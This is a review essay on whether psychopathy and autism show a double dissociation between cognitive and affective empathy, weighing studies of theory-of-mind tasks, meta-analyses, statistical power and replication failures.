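# Cognitive and affective empathy in psychopathy and autism: the double dissociation

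## The components of empathy, the two conditions, and the claim

In everyday use, empathy means understanding what another person thinks or feels and responding to it. Psychologists use the word for several distinct abilities and reactions, and psychopathy and autism have become the main test cases for whether these can be impaired separately. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsivity. Autism is a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication and restricted or repetitive behaviour and interests. According to a common view, people with psychopathy can work out what others think but react little to their distress, while autistic people have trouble working out what others think but do react to their distress. The psychologist James Blair, in *Responding to the emotions of others* (2005), described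 this pattern as a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for a pattern in which each of two groups has an impairment that the other lacks.

### Four responses to a friend's bad news

Suppose Anna gets a bad scan result on the morning of her brother's birthday lunch and decides to tell nobody until the day is over. At lunch, her friend Tom notices that she has hardly eaten and that she laughs a moment after everyone else.

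Tom may work out that Anna has had bad news and wants the others at the table to keep believing she hasn't. This is perspective-taking, which means representing the situation as Anna sees it. It is the main activity in cognitive empathy, the broader term for working out what someone thinks, wants or feels, whether or not one feels anything oneself. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states "theory of mind", mostly in the context of testing it.

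Tom may also begin to feel dread because Anna does. Affective resonance means coming to feel something like what another person feels because that person feels it. Two people being upset at the same time is not enough, since both may be reacting to the same event, as Batson (2011) points out in *These Things Called Empathy*. If Tom were waiting for a scan result of his own, his dread might match Anna's without being caused by it.

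Empathic concern is caring how things go for another person. It doesn't require sharing that person's feeling, since Tom can feel tender and sorry for Anna while she feels frightened. Personal distress is focused on Tom himself. Anna's fear makes him so uneasy that he would like to change seats.

Each of these is easy to imagine without the others. A swindler could read Anna as well as Tom does and care nothing for her, and a small child at the table might catch the gloom without knowing its cause. Batson lists eight states that researchers have called empathy and argues that they are separate states rather than parts of one. Two of them are forms of perspective-taking. Tom can imagine how Anna feels, or how he would feel in her place. If he would want everyone to know at once, the second method gives him the wrong answer about her.

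A study that reports on "affective empathy" may have measured resonance, concern, distress or some mixture. In *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, the term means sharing another person's feelings, which is resonance. *The relation between bystanders' behavioral reactivity to distress and later helping behavior*, a virtual-reality experiment, combines concern and personal distress but excludes resonance. *Impact of Aging on Empathy* includes all three. In *Empathy Impairment in Individuals With Autism Spectrum Conditions From a Multidimensional Perspective*, Song, Nie and colleagues (2019) found that the term's meaning varies between papers and sometimes within one. Yet their own measures of shared feeling include a personal distress scale, because they argue that people who share a sufferer's feelings usually experience this as distress. This inconsistency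 undermines comparisons between conditions, because someone with very little concern and a great deal of personal distress could come out average on a score that adds the two.

### Psychopathy

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, has no separate diagnosis of psychopathy. It includes antisocial personality disorder, which is defined by aggression, impulsivity and violating other people's rights. Viding and McCrory note in *Understanding the development of psychopathy* (2017) that only a minority of people with that diagnosis meet the criteria for psychopathy. This minority differs from the rest in lacking guilt and concern for others' suffering, and in forming shallow attachments. *Psychopathy* (2021), a review, gives a prevalence of about 1% in the general population and up to 25% among prisoners.

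The standard instrument in prisons is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised. A rater interviews the offender, reads the files, and scores 20 items at 0, 1 or 2, for a total of 0 to 40. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes two factors that group the items. The first, interpersonal-affective, covers charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation, as well as lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy and refusal of responsibility. The second, lifestyle-antisocial, includes impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off others, early conduct problems and a varied criminal record. The usual cut-off is 30, although some researchers have proposed 25 for Europe, according to *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity*.

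"Lack of empathy" is one of the checklist's items, so a finding that high scorers lack empathy partly reflects how researchers selected them. Two people with the same total may also have different emotional lives. An offender who scored zero on all four affective items could still reach 32 and pass the cut-off, though that combination must be rare.

Researchers use the term "callous-unemotional traits" for low guilt, low concern for others and shallow emotion in children. They avoid calling children psychopaths because personality is still changing in childhood, and Viding and McCrory consider the label harsh and inaccurate. Parents, teachers or the children themselves rate the traits on a questionnaire. Together with disruptive behaviour, these traits raise the risk of adult psychopathy but do not make it certain. The DSM-5 includes them as "limited prosocial emotions", a specifier that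 clinicians can add to a diagnosis of conduct disorder.

### Autism

An estimated one person in a hundred is autistic, according to *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (Maguire, Warman and colleagues, 2024). Diagnosis is based on the social and repetitive features already mentioned, both present from early in life. Older studies often recruited people with Asperger syndrome, which the DSM-5 merged into a single autism spectrum in 2013. Leo Kanner, the psychiatrist who described autism in 1943, thought the difficulty was emotional and that these children lacked an inborn capacity for "affective contact with other people". The emphasis shifted to cognition in 1985, when Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith reported that autistic children had difficulty with theory of mind. The modern claim of a double dissociation is nearly the opposite of Kanner's description, because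 it places the difficulty in cognitive rather than affective empathy.

### Neither group is uniform

Many researchers divide psychopathy into a primary variant, with low anxiety and emotional detachment, and a secondary variant, with high negative emotion, impulsivity and a larger role for childhood adversity. *Differential associations between mentalizing dimensions and psychopathy subtypes* describes the secondary variant's empathic responses as disorganised or exaggerated, which differs from the popular picture of psychopathy. Averaging across a sample that mixes the variants could give a result that is true of neither. Ramos, Lomba and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women*, note that researchers still disagree over whether psychopathy is a category or the far end of a continuum, and that the prevailing picture of it is based largely on men.

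Autistic people differ from one another at least as much. Some have an intellectual disability while others have university degrees, and differences in verbal ability alone can produce or remove a result. Blair noted that autistic children often did worse than other children at recognising facial expressions, but usually did not when researchers matched the groups for verbal mental age. Some autistic people also have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying their own feelings.

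The two conditions can also overlap. Among 211 autistic adolescents in one study that Maguire and colleagues reviewed, 22% scored above a cut-off for callous-unemotional traits that should pick out about 6% of the general population. It is hard to say how far this reflects real callousness, because a parent filling in a questionnaire may mistake an autistic child's unexpressive manner for coldness. Maguire and colleagues call for better ways of identifying psychopathic traits in autistic people.

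### What a double dissociation is

In this invented example, people with neither condition average 90 out of 100 on each of two tasks, and two clinical groups score as follows.

| | Working out a character's belief | Responding to a character's distress |
|---|---|---|
| Condition X | 60 | 90 |
| Condition Y | 90 | 60 |

This is a double dissociation, meaning that one group is impaired only on the first task and the other only on the second.

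Without the bottom row, we couldn't tell whether condition X damages one particular ability or the belief task is simply harder. People who were tired or had weak language would also lose marks on the harder task but not the easier one. The bottom row rules out a mere difference in difficulty, because if both tasks drew on one general ability and the belief task just demanded more of it, people with condition Y could not pass the hard task and fail the easy one. Neuropsychologists therefore want both rows, though even both leave room for dispute over whether two separate systems explain the results.

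The 90s in the table matter as much as the 60s, and they are harder to establish. Finding no significant difference between a clinical group and a comparison group does not show that the clinical group is unimpaired. A study with 20 people in each group will miss a true difference of half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) about two times in three, and several groups in the studies that Maguire and colleagues reviewed were about that size.

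### Blair's claim and what became of it

Blair's 2005 argument was more careful than the slogan it became. Blair divided empathy into three kinds: cognitive empathy, which the paper equates with theory of mind; motor empathy, the automatic mimicking of other people's expressions and postures; and emotional empathy, chiefly the response to emotion in a face, a voice or a movement. Blair read the evidence as showing that autistic people had difficulty with the first two and "less clear difficulties" with the third. On the same reading, people with psychopathy had no trouble with theory of mind and probably none with mimicry, although Blair knew of no study that had formally tested this. Their emotional deficit covered fearful, sad and possibly disgusted expressions, but not angry, happy or surprised ones.

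The narrowness follows from Blair's account, in which a frightened or sad face acts on the observer as an unpleasant stimulus. A child who hits another child and sees tears learns to avoid hitting, because the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, associates hitting with the unpleasantness. If the amygdala responds weakly, the child does not learn this. "Emotional empathy" in this sense is closer to an aversive reaction than to sympathy, and the observer need not share the victim's feeling or care about it.

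The evidence was uneven across the four combinations of condition and type of empathy. For theory of mind in psychopathy, Blair had four studies, three of which found no impairment. The fourth used a rating scale that is not a typical measure of the ability. There was less evidence on emotional empathy in autism, and most of it concerned whether autistic people could recognise expressions. Recognising that a face is sad is arguably a cognitive skill, and tells us little about whether the person feels anything in response. Blair called the evidence for an emotional impairment in autism weak, but that does not show that there is no impairment.

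In 2008 Blair again distinguished cognitive from emotional empathy. He also distinguished the amygdala's role in linking a stimulus to reward or punishment from its role in particular aspects of social cognition. He classed both psychopathy and autism as disorders of social cognition, but with different impairments.

Later researchers have mostly tested a simpler version of the proposal, which is easier to test and much easier to refute. Maguire and colleagues describe it as difficulty with cognitive but not affective empathy in autism, and the opposite in psychopathy. *Dissecting empathy* states that psychopathy appears to involve problems with resonance, and autism problems with perspective-taking. The simpler version omits mimicry, replaces "less clear" with "not", and extends a deficit for two or three expressions to affective empathy as a whole.

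### How researchers measure empathy, and how large a difference is

Six kinds of measure carry most of the evidence.

- Questionnaires ask people, or those who know them, what they are usually like. The most common is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which, as Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* page explains, has four seven-item scales, among them perspective-taking, empathic concern and personal distress.
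- False-belief stories describe someone who leaves an object in one place and does not see another person move it, then ask where the first person will look.
- Animated triangles drift around a screen as if coaxing or tricking each other, and viewers explain what is going on.
- Photographs of eyes, in the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test, come with a choice of words for what the person is thinking or feeling.
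- Skin conductance tracks tiny changes in sweating while someone watches another person suffer. It registers arousal and cannot tell resonance from personal distress.
- Brain imaging compares activity in regions that usually respond when people think about others' minds, or see others in pain.

Researchers report the results in two main forms. One is Hedges' g, which Song and colleagues use to pool autism studies. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If a comparison group averages 26 on the eyes test, a clinical group averages 24 and the standard deviation is 4, g is about 0.5, conventionally a medium effect. The groups would still overlap heavily, with about three in ten of the comparison group scoring below the clinical group's average.

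The correlation r measures how closely two scores move together across people. It ranges from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that the two scores have in common. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy*, total checklist scores and eyes-test scores correlated at 0.087, so they shared less than 1% of their variation. The correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

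The link found between psychopathic traits and poor cognitive empathy can depend on how empathy is measured and who rates it. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, people with more psychopathic traits tended to rate their own cognitive empathy lower (r = −0.54). On a task that tested cognitive empathy directly, the correlation was −0.04 after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. Part of this gap may exist because the questionnaire on psychopathic traits, like the one on empathy, includes items on how well people understand others' feelings. According to *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, the link is strongest in ratings by parents and teachers, and weak or absent in young people's ratings of themselves.

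## Perspective-taking in psychopathy

If the double dissociation holds, people with psychopathy should be about as good as anyone else at working out what others think. The main reason to expect this is that they manipulate people, which seems to require perspective-taking. For example, someone selling a car with a failing gearbox has to know that the buyer thinks the car is sound, guess which question might change the buyer's mind, and have an answer ready.

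Some deception needs very little insight, which weakens the argument. A man who tells every lonely person the same story about a frozen bank account only needs a few to believe it. We also hear more about the frauds that worked. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, note that flattery from people with psychopathy can seem exaggerated or insincere. They suggest that some of it involves no real understanding of the target, and that researchers should find out how often it succeeds.

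### Three early studies

Blair (1996), in *Theory of Mind in the Psychopath*, compared 25 psychopathic inmates with 25 other inmates on a set of stories by the psychologist Francesca Happé. The characters say things they don't literally mean, as when they lie or joke, and participants explain why. The two groups did equally well, and the psychopathic inmates did significantly better than the most able autistic adults Happé had tested. (*Feeling, caring, knowing* later compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys directly.)

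Richell, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Theory of mind and psychopathy*, gave the eyes test to 19 men who scored 30 or more on the Psychopathy Checklist and 18 who scored 20 or less, all from forensic institutions in the London area. The psychopathic men averaged 23.9 out of 36 and the others 26.3. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and Richell and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people have no general impairment in theory of mind.

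But the psychopathic men scored, on average, half a standard deviation lower than the others. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published averages, meaning the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about one point higher for the psychopathic men to more than five points lower. In an earlier study that Richell and colleagues used for comparison, autistic adults averaged 4.3 points below the general population. The London result is therefore compatible with no deficit or with one as large as the autistic group's. Eight of the 19 psychopathic men scored at or below the autistic average, compared with three of the 18 others, but this difference wasn't significant either.

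Dolan and Fullam (2004), in *Theory of mind and mentalizing ability in antisocial personality disorders*, compared 89 men with antisocial personality disorder, 30 of whom they classed as psychopathic, with 20 healthy men who worked in prisons and secure hospitals. Twenty-nine of the 30 psychopathic men gave the right answer on false-belief stories, as did 19 of the 20 staff. Such stories were designed for children, and a test that nearly everyone passes can't reveal a mild difficulty.

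The harder task tested understanding of faux pas, in which someone says the wrong thing without realising it, such as calling a friend's new curtains ugly. Over ten stories the psychopathic men noticed as many of these as the staff did (8.7 against 8.4). They did much worse on two questions about what the speaker and the listener had in mind, averaging 6.4 on one and 4.9 on the other, while the staff averaged 8.25 on each. Many of the offenders said, for example, that the speaker was just being honest because the curtains were disgusting. Dolan and Fullam thought this reflected indifference more than inability, but the scores are consistent with either.

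The offenders without psychopathy did just as badly on those questions, so the difficulty is not specific to psychopathy. It could come from antisocial personality disorder more generally or from life in prison. The two earlier studies compared psychopathic inmates only with other inmates, so they could not detect a problem that both groups shared. This weakness matters less in the study by Richell and colleagues, because its comparison group scored almost exactly the general-population average on the eyes test.

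### The 2023 meta-analysis

Song, Jones and colleagues (not the team that reviewed empathy in autism) pooled 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants. They included only tasks with right and wrong answers, which ruled out questionnaires, and left out tests of recognising basic facial expressions. They also excluded autistic samples and people with intellectual disabilities.

People with more psychopathic traits do slightly worse on theory-of-mind tasks. The pooled correlation was −0.126 (95% confidence interval −0.168 to −0.083), which means the two scores share about 1.6% of their variation. If a large group were split at the median on both measures, about 46% of those with more psychopathic traits would be in the better half on theory of mind, compared with 54% of those with fewer. Removing outliers barely changed the correlation. Correcting for studies that may be missing from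 the literature strengthened it to −0.164, so selective publication of positive findings probably does not explain the deficit.

Song and colleagues then checked whether the correlation depended on the type of task or participant.

| Results included | Pooled r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring thoughts, intentions and beliefs | −0.146 | −0.236 to −0.056 |
| Inferring feelings | −0.118 | −0.163 to −0.071 |
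| Tasks that meet a strict definition of theory of mind | −0.112 | −0.179 to −0.045 |
| Tasks that do not | −0.135 | −0.188 to −0.081 |
| Adults | −0.147 | −0.198 to −0.097 |
| Children and adolescents | −0.111 | −0.181 to −0.041 |
| Prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions | −0.107 | −0.237 to 0.023 |
| Community samples | −0.170 | −0.218 to −0.123 |

None of these four pairs differed significantly. Under the strict definition, a task must require people to represent a mental state and keep it separate from their own. False-belief stories require both, but the eyes test requires neither, because someone could match the word "bored" to a pair of eyes much as they would label a colour.

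The similar results for thoughts and feelings count against the common claim that people with psychopathy may misjudge what others feel but are good at judging what they think. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (2021) came close to this view. It lists many studies in which people with psychopathy or callous-unemotional traits showed no deficit in inferring thoughts, and describes the evidence on feelings as mixed. The 2023 meta-analysis includes many of the same studies. The reviews differ largely because the earlier one relied on whether each study had reported a deficit, while Song and colleagues averaged the size of the differences, including those too small to be significant in a single study.

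The estimate for prisons and hospitals is the least certain in the table, and its interval includes zero. This matters because most people with high checklist scores are tested in those settings. Studies that used clinicians' ratings of psychopathy did find a significant result (−0.123), but some of them compared offenders with people outside prison, which the faux pas results show can be misleading. Song and colleagues did not test intelligence as a possible explanation.

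They did find one significant difference, a larger deficit for interpersonal and affective traits (−0.130) than for lifestyle and antisocial ones (−0.112), but a gap of 0.018 has little practical importance. In a separate review, Campos and colleagues (2022) also concluded that psychopathic traits differ in how they relate to empathy.

Song and colleagues set their result beside earlier meta-analyses of theory of mind in other conditions, expressed as correlations of the same kind.

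| Condition | Size of the deficit (r) |
|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.48 to 0.53 |
| First-episode psychosis | 0.45 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.30 |
| Major depression | 0.28 |
| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder | 0.21 |
| Psychopathic traits | 0.13 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Research on schizophrenia usually compares diagnosed patients with healthy people, which produces larger correlations than measuring a trait across ordinary volunteers, as many of the psychopathy studies did. Even so, psychopathy has by far the smallest deficit. The deficit in depression, which is not considered a disorder of theory of mind, is about twice as large. Song and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is impaired in psychopathy but is not a core deficit. A strict double dissociation requires cognitive empathy to be unimpaired in psychopathy. A weaker version, in which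 psychopathy affects cognitive empathy much less than some other capacity, is still possible.

### Why the studies disagree

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Song and colleagues calculated that the typical study in their collection had about a 22% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.126. To reach 80%, the usual target, a study needs about 388 people.

That number can be checked by hand. The standard transformation z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) converts a correlation of 0.126 into 0.1267, and the standard error of z in a study of n people is 1/√(n − 3). A one-tailed test at the 5% level, which detects only a deficit, is significant when z is at least 1.645 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to reach that threshold, the true value must be another 0.842 standard errors beyond it, or 2.487 in total. Solving 0.1267 × √(n − 3) = 2.487 gives n ≈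 388. A two-tailed test, which also detects an advantage, requires about 490 people.

With 50 people, as in Blair's study, the same formula gives a power of 22%. Three independent studies of that size would all miss the deficit nearly half the time (0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 ≈ 0.47), so a short run of null results would not be surprising even if the deficit is real.

Small studies with null results can still rule out large deficits. If 50 people show a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.28. That excludes a deficit as large as the one in schizophrenia, but not one the size of the deficit in depression. To show that an ability is intact, researchers would have to decide what size of deficit is too small to matter, then test enough people to exclude anything larger. The three early studies were all far too small to do this.

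Small samples also distort positive findings. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about −0.24 to be significant on a one-tailed test, which is nearly double the pooled estimate. Any study of that size that detects the deficit will therefore overstate it. Across many such studies, some will report that theory of mind is intact and others that it is clearly impaired, even if the true deficit is small and the same everywhere.

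However, Song and colleagues estimated that about 79% of the variation among their results came from real differences between studies rather than chance, and the factors they tested explained little of it. Participants' other traits may explain part of it. Gillespie, Mitchell and Abu-Akel (2017), in *Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies*, showed 55 adults a film of a dinner party and asked what the characters were thinking and feeling. Psychopathic traits were associated with more errors among people who also had more autistic traits, but with fewer errors among the few who reported many psychotic-like experiences. The sample was small, so both patterns need to be replicated.

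A more recent result contradicts the meta-analysis. Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025), in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, used the same film with 92 healthy adults and a questionnaire that separates boldness, meanness and disinhibition. People who scored higher on meanness, which covers callousness and exploiting others, made fewer errors overall and, in particular, were less likely to read too much into what the characters did. This fits the swindler stereotype, but the sample is unusual. Most participants were women of about 20, many of them students, and their meanness scores averaged 44, with a highest score of 57. Gillespie and Abu-Akel acknowledge that their averages were above those in other community samples. The finding should count for little against 42 other studies until someone explains such high scores or replicates it.

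### The avatar and the dots

In all the tasks so far, participants are told to think about someone's mind. People usually get no such instruction in everyday life, and a person who can take another's perspective might seldom do so. Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers looked for this difference between ability and everyday use among prisoners in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (2018).

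Participants saw a picture of a room with an avatar, a computer-drawn person of their own gender and race, facing one of the walls. If there were two dots on the wall in front of the avatar and one on the wall behind, the participant could see three dots but the avatar could see only two. On some trials participants judged how many dots the avatar could see, which requires deliberate perspective-taking. On others they judged how many they could see themselves, so the avatar was irrelevant.

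People in general are slower to report seeing three dots when the avatar can see only two than when it can see all three. The task's designers took this to mean that people work out the avatar's view without intending to, and that the avatar's count then interferes with their own. On this reading, the size of the delay measures automatic perspective-taking.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review from Baskin-Sommers's own laboratory, reports that prisoners with high psychopathy scores did as well as those with low scores when asked about the avatar's view. When they were asked about their own view, the avatar slowed them significantly less than it slowed the low scorers. Poor concentration or low intelligence would not easily produce this result, because being less distracted is an advantage here. Song and colleagues excluded results that consisted only of reaction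 times, so their meta-analysis does not include this one.

The main objection is that the avatar may cause the delay by directing the viewer's attention, without any perspective-taking. An avatar facing left draws attention to the left, so counting is quick if all the dots are there and slower if some are on the right. Langton's *I Don't See It Your Way* (2018) reviews several attempts to separate the two explanations. Some researchers replaced the avatar with an arrow, which has no perspective, and found a delay of about the same size. Others gave the avatar coloured goggles, and the delay disappeared when participants believed the goggles were opaque, as it should if they were tracking what the avatar could see. But a later team failed to replicate this when they asked participants only about their own view. The team suspected that the original participants had been thinking about the avatar's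 view deliberately, because other trials had asked them about it. Drayton and her colleagues also asked for both kinds of judgment, so the same doubt applies to their study.

Langton replaced the avatar with photographs of a real man and, in a second experiment, with a person sitting in the room. On some trials, barriers hid the dots from this person, so their view never matched the participant's. If participants were tracking that view, they should have been no faster when all the dots lay in the direction the person faced. They were still faster, and Langton concluded that the task measures shifts of attention. His first experiment had only 24 participants, but another team had found the same result with barriers and avatars.

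However, in one experiment that Langton describes, avatars caused a larger delay than arrows, and arrows a larger delay than plain two-coloured blocks. This could mean perspective-taking adds to the pull on attention, or simply that human figures attract attention more strongly.

If Langton is right, the prisoners' results need a different explanation. Those with high psychopathy scores may be less affected by any cue irrelevant to their task, whether or not it involves a mind. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* itself describes psychopathy as involving a wider difficulty attending to several streams of information at once.

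### Ability and habit

Baskin-Sommers suggests that people with psychopathy can consider others' thoughts but seem to do so only when it serves a specific goal (Medical Xpress, 2018). *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits, similarly argues that such boys can infer mental states but tend to do so less. Ignoring others' mental states would also keep them from recognizing the harm they do.

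Unlike the claim that perspective-taking is "intact", this account explains how the same person can talk a stranger out of their savings and then fail to notice a friend's embarrassment, since he set out to understand only the stranger. It also fits the gap between measures, because parents and teachers report what a child usually does, while tests measure what the child can do when asked. Brain-imaging studies of responses to other people's pain suggest a similar difference between spontaneous and instructed reactions.

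However, both halves of "can but does not by default" need qualifying. "Can" slightly overstates the ability, since the deficit in the meta-analysis appeared on tasks that told people what to do. The deficit may also grow with task complexity. In one study that *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes, adults with psychopathic traits could tell which object a cartoon character loved, but had trouble relating one character's feelings to another's.

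The claim that people with psychopathy do not take others' perspectives by default rests on much thinner evidence, and depends heavily on a task that may not measure perspective-taking in anyone. Even if the tendency to take others' perspectives is weaker in psychopathy, we don't know why. A person may harm others because their feelings never come to mind, or he may not bother to think about their feelings because he doesn't care about them. In the second case, the weaker tendency would result from low concern rather than a separate deficit in cognitive empathy.

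The first uncertainty would be fairly easy to reduce. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, an undated student project by Callie Jones, was designed to address the arrow problem while measuring psychopathic traits in a community sample. Prisoners could do the same task with an arrow, and with an avatar whose view of the dots is blocked by a barrier. If those with high psychopathy scores were also less affected by the arrow, attention would explain the difference. If they differed from other prisoners only when the avatar could see the dots, that would greatly strengthen the case that they take other people's perspectives less habitually.

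## Perspective-taking in autism

The double dissociation requires that autistic people have clear difficulty working out what others think. The best-known evidence is the 1985 study by Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, in which 20 autistic children took a false-belief task. A puppet called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and a second puppet, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The child must say where Sally will look when she comes back.

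Most of the autistic children chose the box, where the marble was, rather than the basket, where Sally had left it. Many autistic children eventually pass, but much later than other children. According to *Spontaneous theory of mind in autism* (Onda, Ichwansyah and colleagues, 2024), half of typically developing children pass such tasks at about age four, and half of autistic children at about nine.

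### Language and harder tests

Delayed language may explain part of that delay. *Empirical Failures of the Claim* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) cites studies in which vocabulary predicted false-belief scores better than whether the participants were autistic. It also lists other groups who often fail false-belief tests, including deaf or blind children and children with language impairments, Down syndrome or epilepsy. Baron-Cohen long maintained that failure was specific to autism, but has since acknowledged that it may not be.

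Weak language could lower a child's score in more than one way. The child may understand what Sally believes but lose track of the question. But children also learn about minds by talking to people, which may be why deaf children and children with fewer siblings are more likely to fail the task. A language delay could therefore hold back the ability itself, and the low score would then be accurate.

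Baron-Cohen and colleagues tried to take language out of the test by having children put pictures in order. In one set, a girl puts down her teddy bear to smell a flower, a boy takes the bear behind her back, and she turns round open-mouthed. Autistic children scored 1.71 standard deviations lower than typically developing children on such stories. Four other teams repeated the test, and their pooled difference was 0.04 standard deviations. By the usual 95% standard, those replications rule out a difference close to the original one, but not a deficit of about 0.4.

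Older children and adults need a harder test than the Sally-Anne task, such as Happé's Strange Stories, which Blair gave to psychopathic inmates. In a story of this type, a woman might unwrap an ugly lamp from her aunt and tell her it is just what she wanted. A participant who understands the woman's motive would explain that "she didn't want to hurt her aunt" rather than that "she needed a lamp."

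The early studies that Gernsbacher and Yergeau pooled found autistic participants 1.70 standard deviations behind on the Strange Stories. In more than a dozen direct replications, the gap shrank to 0.23. Gernsbacher and Yergeau count this as a failure to replicate because their confidence interval includes zero, but they used a 99.9% interval, which is much wider than the usual 95% one. Their interval extends 0.25 either side of the estimate, so the standard error is about 0.25/3.29 = 0.076, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.38. On those figures, autistic people have a small deficit on the Strange Stories.

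### Passing when asked

Many autistic adults pass these tasks and still find everyday social life hard. Frith and others have suggested that they reach the answers by deliberate reasoning, often with the help of language, rather than by automatically tracking other people's beliefs. Gernsbacher and Yergeau object that this is an after-the-fact excuse for a failed prediction. They also ask why people with communication difficulties would rely on language more than anyone else. But the autistic people who pass tend to be the ones with good language, which weakens this second objection. Answering the first requires testing whether autistic people track beliefs automatically when they don't know they are being tested.

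Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2009), in *Mindblind eyes*, showed a film to 19 adults with Asperger syndrome and 17 adults without it. A puppet hides a ball in one of two boxes while an actor watches from behind a screen. Two windows in the screen light up, a chime sounds, and the actor reaches through the window above the ball. Once viewers have learned this pattern, the actor turns away. The puppet moves the ball to the other box and then removes it, so viewers have no reason of their own to look at either box. When the windows light up again, viewers who have tracked the actor's belief should look at the window above the box where she last saw the ball.

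An eye-tracker recorded where people looked, and their scores ranged from 1 (only at the window that fitted the actor's belief) to −1 (only at the other window), with 0 meaning they looked at both equally. The comparison group averaged 0.42 and the Asperger group almost exactly zero, although everyone in the Asperger group had passed the standard false-belief tests. Senju and colleagues concluded that these adults could reason about beliefs when asked but did not attribute them spontaneously.

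Each person saw only one test trial, and the result was not especially strong (the reported test statistic corresponds to p ≈ 0.03). On a simpler measure, the direction of the first glance, 13 of the 17 comparison adults and 8 of the 19 with Asperger syndrome looked the right way, but the difference was not significant. The groups also may not have been equal when asked directly. On a combined score from seven belief tasks, the Asperger group was about half a standard deviation behind. This difference wasn't significant either, but with groups this small it could easily have been real.

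The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an explanation that involves no mind-reading. Perhaps the actor's turning head distracts non-autistic viewers, so they miss the ball's removal and look where they last saw it. Autistic viewers, if the head distracts them less, would know the ball had gone. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?*, tested this with 32 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults, many more trials, and a comparison condition in which the actor's belief was true. The two groups watched the actor and the puppet for similar lengths of time, and both looked mainly at the puppet while it moved the object, which counts against Heyes's explanation.

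The average looking scores were as follows.

| | Non-autistic adults | Autistic adults |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's belief is false | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Actor's belief is true | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Wu and colleagues found no statistical evidence that autistic adults had a problem specific to false beliefs. They emphasise that the autistic adults scored above chance when the actor's belief was true but not when it was false, while the non-autistic adults scored above chance in both cases. But the gap between the groups was, if anything, wider when the belief was true. The overall difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The autistic adults may have been slightly less inclined to anticipate the actor's next move, whether her belief was true or false, but they were no worse at it in simpler trials where she watched throughout.

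Findings from the film have replicated poorly. Southgate, Senju and a colleague first used it in 2007 to show that two-year-olds anticipate actions based on false beliefs. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports a failure to reproduce this in two samples of young children. FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts, all of which failed. In one of them, only about half the infants anticipated the actor's reach even when they didn't need to consider her beliefs. The film can't test whether infants track beliefs if it doesn't elicit even simple anticipation, and its original designers now advise against using it with infants.

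Adults give better results, though not consistently. Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019), in *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated*, report a mix of successful, partial and failed replications. In the largest study, the multi-laboratory *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), the glances of 703 adults differed depending on whether an actor knew where something was, but those of 521 toddlers did not. This supports the method only in part, because telling knowledge from ignorance is easier than following a false belief.

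Several teams besides Wu's have found differences between autistic and non-autistic adults. In one two-trial study that Wu and colleagues describe, the groups differed on the first trial but not on the second, after they had seen what the actor did. In another, both groups looked first at the actor's face on more than 70% of trials, and the researchers had to discard that data. Onda and colleagues combined the eye-movement method with a reaction-time task and also found a difference, but their groups were small. The differences are mostly in the same direction, which is some reason to take them seriously, but no one has yet shown a large, reliable difference that is specific to beliefs.

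The proposal also resembles the one about psychopathy, where results from the avatar task suggested that prisoners can take another person's perspective but don't do so by default. If both proposals were right, the two conditions would share this pattern, and a measure of spontaneous perspective-taking might not distinguish between them.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing

If false-belief tasks, the Strange Stories and the eyes test all measured one ability, people who did well on one would tend to do well on the others. But Gernsbacher and Yergeau found an average correlation of only 0.089 between the Strange Stories and the eyes test across 27 samples. They cite similar failures to correlate for most other pairs of tasks, including pairs with faux pas stories or animated triangles.

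The low correlation may be partly an artefact. In Wu's study, both groups averaged more than 13 out of 16 on the Strange Stories, and scores bunched near the maximum can't vary much with scores on other tasks. Still, a correlation this low makes it hard to treat a single task as a measure of theory of mind in general, because someone could do badly on one task and fine on another.

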